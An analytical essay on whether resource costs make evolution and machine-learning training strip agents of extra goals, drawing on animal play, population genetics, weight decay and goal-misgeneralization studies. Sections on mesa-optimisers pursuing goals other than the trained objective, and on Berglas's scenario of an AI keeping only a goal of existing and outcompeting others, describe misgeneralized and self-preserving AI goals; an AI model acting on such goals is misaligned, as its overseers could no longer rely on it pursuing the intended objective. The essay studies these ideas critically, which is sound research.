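# Do Resource Costs Remove Extra Goals from Evolved and Trained Agents?

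## What the question asks

Evolution and machine learning both produce agents by selection. In evolution, the organisms that leave the most descendants shape the next generation. In machine learning, training repeatedly adjusts a program to score better on a measure its designers chose. Agents produced either way usually pursue more than the one thing the process rewards. Animals seek warmth, company and play, and trained programs sometimes go after objects that don't raise their score. Each of these pursuits takes energy, memory, computation or time. Some people conclude that competition or further training will remove such pursuits and leave agents with a single goal. Critics reply that the resource costs are too small or fall in the wrong place to have this effect, or that the benefits of the pursuits outweigh them.

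Play is a convenient case. Young Assamese macaques in Thailand spend a lot of time wrestling and romping, and Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015), in *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, found that the more playful ones grow more slowly. Lee (2015), in *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys*, reports a 30 percent slowdown and says the monkeys kept playing in seasons when food was short. This is puzzling if natural selection should eliminate behaviour that has costs and no benefits, a premise stated in *A childhood dilemma*, innovations report's press text on the same study.

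For macaques to stop playing because play slows their growth, some monkeys would have to be born with less appetite for play and pass that difference on to their young. Their extra growth would have to lead to more surviving offspring, since body size matters to selection only insofar as it affects offspring. That gain would have to outweigh what the monkeys lost by playing less, and they would lose something, because the more playful monkeys acquired motor skills faster. All this would have to continue for many generations.

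The same question applies to trained programs. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behavior to collect more of a numerical reward. The agent moved through mazes that held keys and chests. Opening a chest earned reward and used up one key; picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In later mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest. The surplus keys had no use, and fetching them delayed the reward. But there were no surplus keys during training, so collecting them never lowered the agent's score while it was still learning.

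### The terms

The *core objective* is what the selecting process rewards. In evolution this is reproductive success, and in training it is reward or low loss (the loss is a number that measures a network's error). An *extra goal* is anything else an agent pursues for its own sake. A *proxy goal* is an extra goal that served the core objective in the conditions where selection took place. Hunger and the taste for sugar are standard examples, and Langosco and colleagues say that people care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. A *pure optimiser* is an agent with no goal except the core objective.

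The macaques' play is an extra goal, and it is also a proxy goal because it builds motor skills. Gathering keys was a proxy goal in the training mazes. It is harder to find an extra goal that has never served anything. Stone juggling by captive otters is a possible example. *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* (Allison, Reed and colleagues, 2020) reports that, at three British sites, frequent jugglers were no faster than other otters at getting minced meat out of medicine bottles, tennis balls and toy bricks. This is evidence against the proposal that juggling improves skill at extracting food. The researchers still think that juggling may help young otters develop their movements. They also found that otters juggled more when hungry, which suggests that juggling is misdirected foraging and perhaps not a separate goal.

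The words "for its own sake" also need care. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A designer searched for a bottle cap shape that would keep water in, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything and has no goal. On this account, most organisms, such as plants, are closer to the bottle cap than to a planner, because they follow rules of thumb that evolution has already selected. A trained system that searches for ways to reach a goal is a *mesa-optimiser*, and its goal may differ from the one it was trained on. Behaviour alone does not establish whether a system is a mesa-optimiser, because that depends on its internal workings. Langosco and colleagues infer the goal of gathering keys from what their agent did, and they do not claim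 to have found a mesa-optimiser.

### Three readings of "core objective"

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "core objective", or a similar phrase, to mean different things. Hubinger and colleagues name two of these. The *base objective* is the criterion the selecting process uses to choose between systems, which is the sense defined above. The *mesa-objective* is the criterion a mesa-optimiser uses to choose between its possible outputs, which amounts to the agent's own final goal.

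In one of their examples, an agent earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its behavior in those mazes wouldn't show which. Among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent that seeks red things would ignore the doors. This agent has an extra goal and lacks the core one if we judge it by the base objective, but it has no extra goals if we judge it by its own final goal. An argument that extra machinery uses a lot of resources might explain why an agent ends up with one goal rather than ten, but we would need a further argument to show that this goal is the one training rewarded.

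The meaning of "core objective" also affects whose resource costs count. If the core objective is what selection rewards, the question is whether selection removes goals that lower reproductive success or reward. If it is the agent's own final goal, the question is whether the agent would choose to drop its other goals. The resources they use give it a weaker reason to do so, because an agent that values keys for themselves does not regard the time spent fetching them as wasted.

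Some other writers mean that intelligence itself, or power, is the goal that remains once all others are gone. On that reading, reproduction and reward are extra goals too, so even a perfectly faithful reward-seeker would still have an extra goal. But thinking also uses resources. *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, a blog post about penalties on computation, illustrates this with a slot machine that prints tickets worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The player may cash in only the best ticket. If the best so far is worth x, one more ticket adds (1 − x)²/2 on average. A player who pays 0.02 per ticket should therefore stop at the first ticket worth 0.8 or more, and one who pays over 0.5 should never start. If the tickets represent candidate plans and the ticket price represents the effort of thinking them up, an agent that wants the best overall result stops thinking well short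 of the best plan. So the argument from resource costs, applied consistently, applies to intelligence as much as to play.

### Two selecting processes

Natural selection needs a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and differ in how many offspring they leave. If a heritable difference makes some macaques slightly less playful, and these macaques leave slightly more young, their share of the population tends to rise over generations. Selection works on whole animals, so a monkey with a wasteful habit and excellent eyesight may out-reproduce a monkey without the habit that sees badly. The habit then spreads along with the good eyesight. Over many generations, sexual reproduction shuffles genes into new combinations, and each gene's own effect begins to influence how common it becomes.

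Gradient descent, the usual method for training a neural network, adjusts a single network instead of selecting among a population. The network turns inputs into outputs using a large collection of numbers called parameters. Gradient descent measures the loss on some examples and calculates, for each parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with new examples, often many times. In reinforcement learning, the same procedure raises expected reward. Because each parameter gets its own correction, gradient descent can in principle shrink one part of the network and leave the rest alone. But a parameter that doesn't affect the loss gets no correction, so it can stay unchanged indefinitely.

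Resource use also affects evolution and training differently. Food that an animal uses to maintain a useless circuit can't go to growth or milk. In training, the loss includes only what the designers put in it. A standard network does roughly the same amount of arithmetic on an input whatever goals its parameters encode, and the loss doesn't include the electricity used. Designers can add a penalty for computation. The post on mild behaviour cites a method by Alex Graves in which a network controls how long it computes and the loss includes a penalty for the time it takes.

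Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution, with natural selection as the training procedure and the human brain as the mesa-optimiser. They warn that the comparison would not survive close scrutiny, and offer it as an analogy and, to some extent, as proof that a mesa-optimiser can arise. The same caution applies to extending results about resource costs from animals to trained networks.

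### Holding costs and acting costs

A goal can have two kinds of resource cost. The *holding cost* is what it takes to store and run the mechanism behind the goal, whether or not the agent acts on it. In a macaque, this includes growing the nerve cells that make chasing attractive and keeping them alive while the animal sleeps. In a network, it is the capacity taken up by the parameters that make keys attractive, whether or not the maze has keys. Some training rules penalize the use of that capacity, most commonly through weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step unless the gradient from the data offsets it.

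The *acting cost* is the time and resources an agent spends when it pursues the goal. For the key-gathering agent, this is the detour. Reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. With a plausible discount factor of 0.99 per step, a chest opened twenty steps late is worth about 18 percent less. For animals, Lee cites a study of pronghorn, a North American antelope, in which a fawn that skipped play and put the energy into growth could expect to weigh 7 percent more by its twelfth week. Kittens spend at most 9 percent of their daily energy on play. The acting cost also includes danger, since seals that play in the surf are easy prey for sharks.

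An agent can often reduce an acting cost without losing the goal. *Play Behavior* (1982) describes an experiment in which white-tailed deer fawns given a third less milk played 35 percent less but did not stop playing. They also grazed 62 percent more, which made up almost all of the missing energy. An animal that can adjust like this spends energy on its habit mainly when it has energy to spare, which weakens selection against the mechanism behind the habit. An agent can't reduce the holding cost this way, but that cost is probably much smaller than the acting cost in most animals, and it is certainly harder to measure.

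Deliberation doesn't fit neatly into either kind of cost. An agent with several goals may have to weigh each plan against all of them, even when it acts on only one. Because this work recurs at every decision, it fits best under holding costs. The post on mild behaviour makes a related distinction between the computation used to choose a plan and the computation used to carry it out, but acknowledges that the two are hard to separate in practice.

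### Four conditions

An extra goal can disappear by accident, through a chance mutation that happens to spread or an unlucky run of training data. Its cost is what removes it only if four conditions all hold. The claim that only pure optimisers survive in the long run requires all four to hold for every extra goal, so a single lasting goal that fails one of them is enough to refute it.

**The selecting process must register the cost**, which it did not for the key-gathering agent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a training level *non-distinguishing* if every policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one. However often the agent plays such a level, it gets no training signal against pursuing the proxy optimally. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar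 case, in which an agent collects apples and can pick up shields against monsters. A shield and a monster destroy each other when they collide. An agent trained on 25-step episodes gathered more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step episodes. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to remove the difference, because the agent then met situations without monsters, where gathering shields wastes time.

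**For an extra goal to be removed, its disadvantage must exceed the noise and any benefit it brings.** Survival is partly luck, and so is the choice of examples in a training step, so chance can outweigh a small enough disadvantage. How small depends on population size in evolution and on the details of the process in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give an example from training. If 1 percent of levels expose the proxy and the maximum reward per level is 1, ignoring the true goal on those levels lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. A training run that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score can therefore leave the proxy intact. In their version of the keys and chests task, standard training left the proxy in place until about 10 percent of levels exposed it, though 1 percent was enough to remove it in an easier maze task. Methods that seek out the levels where the agent falls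 furthest short mostly did better at low percentages, because they trained the agent more often on levels that expose the proxy.

Selection can act against a behaviour's energy use and still keep the behaviour if its benefits are large enough. *The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) models a young mammal that divides its free time between foraging, play and rest. Play burned 3 units of energy per step to foraging's 2, brought in no food, and taught the animal less. The best strategy still included play, largely because a playing animal was in less danger from predators than a foraging one. The amount of energy play could use and still persist depended on what it taught. When play taught the animal to avoid predators, it made up at least 5 percent of lifetime activity as long as it burned no more than 5 units. When it taught foraging, it fell below that share at anything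 above 3. When it was the only way to practise a skill needed for reproduction, it persisted at every level tested, up to 14. The model assumes that play teaches something, which biologists dispute, so it shows that benefits can outweigh energy use, but not that they do so for play in any real species.

Proxy goals can also have a more general benefit. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work by Singh and others, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. For an evolved animal, for example, food is a frequent and clear signal, while the number of grandchildren is a signal that comes late and only once.

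**A variant without the goal must be reachable.** Natural selection can act only on the variants that mutation and recombination supply. If the genes behind an appetite for play also build something a monkey needs, a mutation that removes the appetite does damage elsewhere, so selection never has a monkey that lacks only the appetite. Gradient descent has to find a path of small steps, most of which lower the loss. An agent that steers by redness needs some sensitivity to the shape of doors before giving up redness can improve its score. How easily either process can remove a goal therefore depends on how the goal is built in, which may differ greatly between two agents with the same goals.

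**There must be enough time.** Selection can take very many generations to remove a slightly disadvantageous trait, and the environment may change first. Hubinger and colleagues mention people who decide not to have children, a choice that lowers their reproductive fitness. Modern contraception, which made that choice much easier, has existed for only a few human generations, so the persistence of such desires today is weak evidence about whether selection would eventually remove them. Training also lasts only as long as its designers choose. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained some of their agents for substantially longer and found the proxy goal only slightly less persistent.

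## How large a cost must be before it removes a goal

Population genetics has standard formulas for how fast selection removes a costly trait and how often chance prevents its removal. Training has no single equivalent, but its update rules allow similar calculations. The simplest calculations assume that the trait has no benefit, which favours the view that resource costs remove extra goals.

### Time in a very large population

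Suppose animals with an extra goal leave a fraction c fewer offspring, on average, than animals without it. If c = 0.01, they leave 99 offspring for every 100 left by the others. Let x be the share of the population that has the goal. If c is small and offspring inherit the goal intact, x falls by about c·x(1 − x) each generation. The factor x(1 − x) appears because selection can change x only when both kinds of animal are present. It is largest when half the population has the goal, and about 25 times smaller when only 1 percent has it.

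Each generation multiplies the odds, x/(1 − x), by about e^(−c). A fall from a 50 percent share to a 1 percent share reduces the odds from 1 to 1/99, which takes ln(99)/c, or about 4.6/c, generations. That is 460 generations for c = 0.01 and 4.6 million for c = 0.000001. In a species with 25 years between generations, the fall takes 11,500 years in the first case and 115 million years in the second.

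These figures leave out the first half of the process, when a mutation that removes the goal spreads from a single animal. If the mutation begins as one gene copy among 200 million and saves one part in a million, it would take about 19 million generations to reach half the population, assuming it isn't lost by chance first.

### Chance in a finite population

Usually an accident does wipe it out. The first animal with the mutation may die young for unrelated reasons, and even a common variant rises and falls as some families happen to do better than others. Biologists call these random changes genetic drift. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, calculated how likely a mutant gene is to spread to the whole population in spite of them:

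u = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here u is the probability that the mutant gene spreads to the whole population, and s is its relative advantage. For a mutant that lacks a costly trait, s equals c, the cost it avoids. N is the number of breeding individuals, each with two copies of every gene.

Kimura derived the formula by assuming that the mutant's share x changes a little each generation, partly through selection and partly at random. The average change is s·x(1 − x), and the variance of the random change is x(1 − x)/(2N). Twice the average change divided by the variance is 4Ns for every x, so the strength of selection relative to chance depends only on the product Ns. A variant that starts with a share p takes over with probability (1 − e^(−4Nsp))/(1 − e^(−4Ns)). A new mutation starts as one copy among 2N, so setting p = 1/(2N) gives the formula for u.

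A mutation with no effect on reproduction takes over with probability 1/(2N), because each of the 2N copies of the gene in the population is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. If a mutation saves enough resources to raise reproduction by one part in a million, its probability with N = 10,000 is 0.000051, about 2 percent higher than the neutral 0.00005. With N = 100 million, its probability is 0.000002, about 400 times the neutral 0.000000005. Such a mutation still fails 499,999 times out of 500,000, but a population that large produces many of them.

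Even if half of the gene copies in the small population of 10,000 animals already lack the trait, the variant without it takes over with a probability of only 50.5 percent. Among 100 million animals, the same starting share makes its takeover practically certain.

| Relative cost of the trait | Generations to fall from 50% to 1%, ignoring chance | Success of a mutant without the trait, relative to a neutral one, N = 10,000 | The same, N = 100 million |
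|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 460 | about 400 times | about 4 million times |
| 0.0001 | 46,000 | 4.1 times | 40,000 times |
| 0.000001 | 4.6 million | 1.02 times | 400 times |
| 0.00000001 | 460 million | 1.0002 times | 4.1 times |

The ratios in the last two columns also give how much faster a species loses the trait in the long run. A population twice as large produces twice as many neutral mutants, each half as likely to take over, so the rate of neutral change does not depend on population size. A species with 10,000 breeding animals would therefore lose a trait that lowers fitness by one part in a million only about 2 percent faster than a trait that has no effect on fitness.

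Kimura's formula also holds for negative s, so it covers a new goal that reduces fitness. If the reduction is one part in a million and N = 10,000, the goal has 98 percent of a neutral mutation's chance of spreading through the population. At N = 100 million, its chance is practically zero.

In real populations, numbers fluctuate and some animals have many more offspring than others. Biologists therefore use the effective population size, Ne, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of random change in gene frequencies. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, note that Ne is generally far smaller than the actual population. As a rule of thumb, selection has little influence on fitness effects smaller than 1/Ne, or 1/(2Ne) where each individual carries two copies of every gene.

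A trait can disappear even if its cost is below this threshold. *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation* describes two ways microbes can lose the ability to form spores once they no longer need it. Random mutations may accumulate in the genes involved because selection no longer removes them, or selection may favour deletions that save energy. An extra goal with no benefit could also be lost through random mutation, so its disappearance would not show that its cost had removed it.

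### The energy cost of a gene

How these thresholds apply depends on how large the costs of traits are. In *The bioenergetic costs of a gene*, Lynch and Marinov (2015) estimated the energy cost of a gene in molecules of ATP, cells' main energy carrier. They added up the costs of the gene's DNA, RNA and protein and compared the total with the energy the cell uses in its lifetime. The costs were usually large enough for selection to act on in bacteria, but usually not in eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have nuclei, including all animals and plants) with a lot of genetic drift. A gene's share of the cell's energy use also falls as cells get larger.

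*The Costs of Cellular Features* (2022), a textbook chapter that draws heavily on this work, gives the conversion from energy to reproductive success. If a gene takes a fraction f of a cell's energy budget, the cell needs proportionally longer to gather the energy to divide, which puts it at a selective disadvantage of roughly 0.69·f (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2). Building an *E. coli* bacterium takes about 30 billion ATP, and the protein from an average gene takes about 30 million of that, one part in a thousand. Just copying 1,000 letters of DNA takes 100,000 ATP, about three parts in a million. Bacteria typically have an effective population size of around 100 million, so selection can remove useless insertions as short as 10 letters.

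The same calculation gives a very different result for humans. In a cell of typical size for a multicellular organism, 100,000 letters of useless DNA take only about one part in a million of the energy budget. That is well below the threshold of 50 parts in a million, which follows from a historical human effective population size of about 10,000. Proteins take far more energy than DNA, so a gene that the cell uses heavily can still exceed the threshold. *The Costs of Cellular Features* puts the disadvantage at between 10^(−6) and 10^(−3) for almost all *E. coli* genes, and as low as 10^(−9) for some genes in eukaryotes.

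Yeast is an exception among eukaryotes. Schavemaker and Lynch report that duplicating any gene in baker's yeast uses enough resources for selection to oppose it, while many genes in the nematode *C. elegans* and the plant *Arabidopsis* could be duplicated without selection opposing it. Even in microbes, selection probably doesn't tune resource use exactly. *A Theoretical Lower Bound for Selection on the Expression Levels of Proteins* (Price and Arkin, 2016) uses simple models to estimate the effect of making too much or too little of a protein. It finds strong selection against twofold changes but predicts that small changes would be effectively neutral for most genes.

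Most of the resources an animal uses to hold a goal go to nerve cells. These studies do not measure that use, but it can be estimated roughly. The human brain is usually said to use about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so a circuit that took up one ten-thousandth of the brain would use about 20 parts in a million. If each percentage point of energy saved led to one percent more offspring, this would fall below the human threshold of 50 parts in a million. In an insect with an effective population size of one million, the threshold is 0.5 parts in a million, so a circuit that used the same share of energy would be far above it. The one-for-one conversion from energy to offspring is a guess, though, because energy limits reproduction much more in a famine than in a good season.

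The cost of acting on a goal could be well above the threshold. A pronghorn fawn that skips play could gain 7 percent in weight. If only a hundredth of that gain carried over into offspring, the cost of play would be 700 parts in a million, which is 14 times the threshold for a species with an effective population size of 10,000. If play persists in such a species, that is probably because it brings some benefit or because selection cannot easily remove it, rather than because its cost is too small to matter.

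### Holding costs in training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense network uses every parameter for every token, usually in one multiplication and one addition. A network with 10 billion parameters therefore performs roughly 20 billion operations per token, plus some that depend on the length of the text. This total is the same whether the network has one goal or ten. Sparse networks use only some of their parameters for each token, but designers normally fix how many, so an extra goal adds no computation per token there either.

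A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers may use more tokens if it weighs several goals, but the extra length affects training only if the designers penalise or limit it. Otherwise, the pressure against keeping an extra goal comes from weight decay, from competition for capacity within the network, or from engineers shrinking the network after training.

Many engineers train language models with an algorithm called AdamW, which updates each parameter, or weight, w as follows:

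new w = (1 − ηλ)·w − η·g

The learning rate η sets the size of each step, and λ sets the strength of the decay. The data enter through g, a running average of recent gradients divided by their typical size. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) calls this form of decay decoupled because the factor 1 − ηλ shrinks the weight directly. The alternative is to add a penalty proportional to w² to the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that under Adam, AdamW's predecessor, such a penalty shrinks weights with large gradients less than others. AdamW shrinks all weights at the same rate, and the guide gives λ = 0.1 as typical for language models.

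With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, each step removes one part in 100,000 of every weight. If the loss does not depend on a weight, g is zero and nothing opposes the decay. The weight still has 99 percent of its size after 1,000 steps and takes about 69,000 steps to halve.

Weight decay also limits how long early training affects the weights. *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset* (2024) shows that a weight is a moving average of past updates, weighted toward recent ones. According to *Straight to Zero* (2025), the average covers roughly the last 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps at these settings. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during training, which also weakens the decay. If the rate falls linearly from 0.0001 to zero over 100,000 steps, a weight changed only by decay ends at 61 percent of its original size, compared with 37 percent at a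 constant rate.

Even a slightly useful weight can persist despite this decay. It stops shrinking when g is equal in size to λw and opposite in sign, so that the correction from the data balances the decay. For a weight of 0.02, g has to average only 0.002. The weight's average gradient therefore needs to be only 0.2 percent of the typical size of its gradients, most of which may be noise.

Weight decay may not penalise goals at all in large language models. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, studied language models that saw their training data about once. They found that weight decay was equivalent to changing the effective learning rate and had no regularising effect, meaning it did not restrain what the network could fit. They also trained image classifiers that ended up with the same total weight size but different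 error rates on new images. *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?* (2026) likewise studies how weight decay influences the course of training, rather than its classical role as a fixed penalty.

Many networks also rescale the signals that pass between their layers. If all the weights in such a layer shrink by half, the rescaling cancels the change and the network behaves as before. Weight decay can therefore remove a goal only if the weights that produce it shrink relative to the others. This may be more likely in small networks trained many times on the same data.

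Competition for capacity resembles what biologists call an opportunity cost. *The Costs of Cellular Features* uses the term for raw materials that a cell puts into one trait and cannot use elsewhere. A network with more weights than its task needs loses nothing by using some of them for a useless goal. If the network is short of weights, however, using those weights for something else could lower the loss. Gradient descent will then tend to reuse them, as long as it can make the change through a series of small improvements.

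Engineers can also shrink a network after training, by pruning or by distillation. Pruning deletes the weights that seem to matter least, and engineers often judge this by how much the error rises without them. Pruning may therefore remove a goal that doesn't affect the network's behavior on the examples used to measure that error. In distillation, a smaller network learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Goals that influence those outputs, even wasteful ones, are more likely to pass to the smaller network than goals that never influence them.

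### Acting costs in training

In reinforcement learning with discounting, a reward of size R that arrives after t steps counts as γ^t·R, where γ (gamma) is the discount factor. A detour of d steps on the way to the reward reduces its value by a fraction 1 − γ^d. With γ = 0.99, a five-step detour reduces it by about 4.9 percent. If a trait lowered an animal's reproductive success by that percentage, selection in a large population would reduce the trait's frequency from 50 percent to 1 percent in under 100 generations.

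The loss depends heavily on the discount factor, which the designers choose. With γ = 0.999, the loss from the same detour is only 0.5 percent. With γ = 1, there is no loss unless time runs out or the detour changes the reward in some other way.

Randomness also matters here, as it does in small populations. Suppose the reward is at most 1, and luck alone makes it vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. Distinguishing a loss of 0.049 from luck with reasonable confidence would require about 830 episodes with the detour and 830 without it. If the opportunity for the detour comes up once in a thousand episodes, the comparison takes about 1.7 million episodes. The same noise affects gradient descent, although it doesn't run a statistical test before each update.

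A goal that never leads to a wasteful action during training has no acting cost there, and this was the key-gathering agent's situation.

### What the formulas leave out

So far, c has stood for a pure loss, but a trait may also bring benefits. Schavemaker and Lynch define the fitness of a cell with a new trait as 1 − C + b, where C is the trait's share of the energy budget and b is its benefit, so selection depends only on the difference between C and b. They cite a survey of 200 species of single-celled organisms in which building flagella, the whip-like structures used for swimming, mostly took between 0.1 and 40 percent of the energy budget. Selection can remove many costs thousands of times smaller than these. In a model of one kind of plankton, a cell that swims up for light and down for nitrogen gains a benefit many times larger than the cost of its flagellum.

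The energy figures can also understate a cost. Schavemaker and Lynch describe an experiment in which researchers made *E. coli* produce the proteins for digesting the sugar lactose when none was present. Growth slowed more than a simple proportional model predicted, perhaps partly because the proteins interfered with other processes in the cell. For some species, energy may not be the scarcest resource, and *Effect of cellular nutrient economy on the evolution of genome size* estimates the cost of DNA in nitrogen and phosphorus instead.

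A changing environment makes removal less certain, because the advantage of losing the goal then varies. Kimura gives an example in which a gene's average advantage is one tenth of the variance in that advantage, as it would be if the advantage averaged 0.1 percent per generation but typically swung about 10 percent either way. Even in a very large population, such a gene has only about a 3 percent chance of taking over from a starting share of 1 percent. If the advantage were a constant 0.1 percent, the gene would be practically certain to take over.

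A trait with no current benefit may also become useful later. *A Comparison of the Costs and Benefits of Bacterial Gene Expression* examined *E. coli* growing on glucose and minimal nutrients. Genes with no detectable benefit accounted for 31 percent of the protein the cells made, or about 22 percent after correcting for genes that can substitute for one another. Some of these genes are probably useful on other foods or under stress. An extra goal could persist for the same reason if it helps only in rare bad years.

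The formulas also treat each trait as separate from the rest of the organism. *From Bad to Good* points out that Kimura's equation assumes a mutant lineage undergoes no further changes before it takes over or dies out, although a later mutation may make up for the harm of an earlier one. If a mutation that removes a goal also does damage elsewhere, s must include both effects. For example, a saving of one part in a million and a loss of two parts in a million give s = −0.000001, so selection favours keeping the goal.

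## Does competition leave only pure optimisers?

Drift toward pure optimisation is the claimed tendency of agents under selection to lose their extra goals in the long run. The best-known arguments for it concern future minds that run on computers. These minds could copy themselves in moments and exist in enormous numbers, so they would lack the long generations and small populations that let many animals keep traits that reduce their fitness.

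### Work without play

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways competition among such minds could go badly. Both involve uploads, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, built from very detailed scans. In one scenario, uploads learn to split their abilities into modules and rent them from one another. An upload might hire an arithmetic module to do its accounts, a language module to phrase its thoughts and an executive module to run its personal life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves enjoy it but are less efficient, and over time the uploads that hire modules outcompete them. The result could be a rich and technically advanced society in which nobody is conscious.

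In the other scenario, workers stay conscious but lose everything they now do for its own sake, such as joking, dancing, sport and friendship. These pursuits helped our ancestors reproduce, but Bostrom sees no guarantee that they will keep helping. The fittest worker might spend all its time on drab, repetitive tasks that improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

The scenario of endless work is a clear case of drift toward pure optimisation. In the scenario where uploads rent modules, they lose abilities but still have goals, which a hired executive module begins by scanning. Bostrom also accepts that modules might have to fit together so closely that the most efficient unit is about the size of a human mind, though he sees no strong reason to expect this. He uses both scenarios to undermine confidence that evolution leads somewhere good by default, without claiming that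 either will happen.

Bostrom argues that people now live in an evolutionary disequilibrium. Their desires fit an older environment, and many couples have far fewer children than they could support. This is one reason why economies have grown faster than populations and average incomes have risen. Uploads could end this disequilibrium quickly. A population that doubled every week would grow more than a million billion times larger in a year, and no economy could keep up. Income would fall until an upload could barely pay for the computer it ran on, and one that spent an hour on a game would not earn its running costs for that hour. Fast copying would also speed up selection. A trait with a 1 percent disadvantage takes 460 generations to fall from half the population to 1 percent, which would be 15 months if a generation lasted a day.

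The survivors might still have more than one goal. Bostrom asks how human preferences would evolve if technology and society stayed as they are now. People might come to want reproductive success itself, which would bring them closer to pure optimisers. Or they might develop a strong instinctive dislike of birth control, which would be a new proxy goal. Selection favours whatever raises the number of offspring, and a dislike of birth control could do this as well as a desire for reproductive success. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, mentions a similar range of outcomes for digital minds, which might evolve more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. A mind that worked because it loved working would have an extra goal even if it did nothing else.

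### Showing off

Some traits and activities that look useless serve as advertising. Only a healthy peacock can grow and maintain an enormous tail, so the tail is a reliable signal of health, and peahens have evolved to find it attractive. Parties, poetry and expensive clothes may send similar signals about people. If future agents also had to prove their qualities to one another, some play might survive for that reason.

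Bostrom gives three reasons for doubt. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads that reproduce by copying don't need mates. Agents may also find ways to prove their worth that use fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on designer suits, and future auditors might be able to inspect a mind directly. Finally, the displays that survived might have no value in themselves. He cites the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl in the American Northwest, in which competing chiefs had vast amounts of wealth destroyed in public.

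The worry that displays would be worthless is about how good the future would be, not whether extra goals survive. Agents that loved burning their own property would be wasteful, but they would not be pure optimisers. Agents that reproduce asexually have no mates to impress, but they could still display to employers, allies and trading partners. Auditing is a more serious threat to display, at least where auditors can see what matters and can't be bribed. Even where display is useful, an agent could perform purely to advertise itself, without loving the activity, so the benefits of display do more to preserve the activity than the love of it.

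### Extinction and a shrinking share

Bostrom distinguishes two ways agents with richer goals could lose out. They could run out of resources and die out, or they could survive, perhaps in growing numbers, while their share of the world's population and wealth shrinks. Suppose agents with and without hobbies start out in equal numbers, and those with hobbies increase by 2 percent a year while those without increase by 3 percent. After 500 years there would be about 20,000 times as many hobbyists as at the start, but they would make up less than 1 percent of all agents. Competition would not have left only pure optimisers, but Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because the other agents would have consumed resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

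The outcome depends largely on whether the majority can take what the minority owns. Bostrom doubts that a free market would protect the hobbyists, because more productive agents might take their property by force or lobby for laws that favour taking it. Hobbyists might also lose their tastes for reasons unrelated to competition. If one in a thousand lost interest each generation and nobody moved the other way, half would be gone after about 690 generations, even if hobbies used no resources. People who want hobbyists to exist in the far future may also each rely on someone else to protect them.

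He also gives a reason to hope that agents with hobbies could survive. When two species compete for the same food, the less efficient one usually dies out, but plants and animals can't make treaties. Advanced agents might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance and let others verify this by inspecting their minds. In a war over resources, each coalition would bargain for supporters, so the sides would probably not divide neatly into agents with hobbies and agents without. Hobbyists who joined the winning side on good terms could be safe for ever.

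### The AI that forgets about paperclips

The *orthogonality thesis*, popularised by Bostrom, holds that an agent's intelligence and final goals are independent, so a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. In *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas argues that competition would make the pairing of high intelligence with an arbitrary goal unstable. He imagines several superintelligent AIs that make paperclips, one of which loses this goal through a random error and is left only with the goal of existing. Because it no longer uses resources to make paperclips, it gradually becomes better at existing than the others and displaces them. Berglas compares giving an AI a goal to balancing a pencil on its point, since a puff of wind will eventually knock the pencil over and it will never stand up again by itself.

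The story works only if the error removes the AI's goal of making paperclips and leaves a separate drive to survive. An AI that keeps itself running only to make paperclips has no reason to continue once it stops caring about them. Berglas replies that existence is the one real goal of everything that lasts, and his examples include apple trees and toasters. But a toaster that makes good toast stays in the kitchen without having any goal of staying there, so Berglas is treating what selection rewards as what the agent pursues.

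He also assumes that the other AIs go on making paperclips throughout the contest. This uses resources they could have put into competing, which could be fatal if the contest is close. An AI that planned to make its paperclips later would only need the resources to remember the plan.

### Goals that can wait

Postponing other goals can make a large difference in a race to settle space, because an agent can copy itself and claim territory now in order to do something else later. Assadi describes a more pessimistic view that he credits to the economist Robin Hanson. On this view, agents that want to use the resources of space for anything besides reproduction gradually lose out to agents that only copy themselves and claim more territory.

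Suppose two civilisations begin to spread at the same time through an otherwise empty universe. The builders want to fill it with happy people, and the spreaders want only to spread. The builders' probes can behave just like the spreaders' probes until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start building. Until then, the builders' probes differ only in carrying extra instructions.

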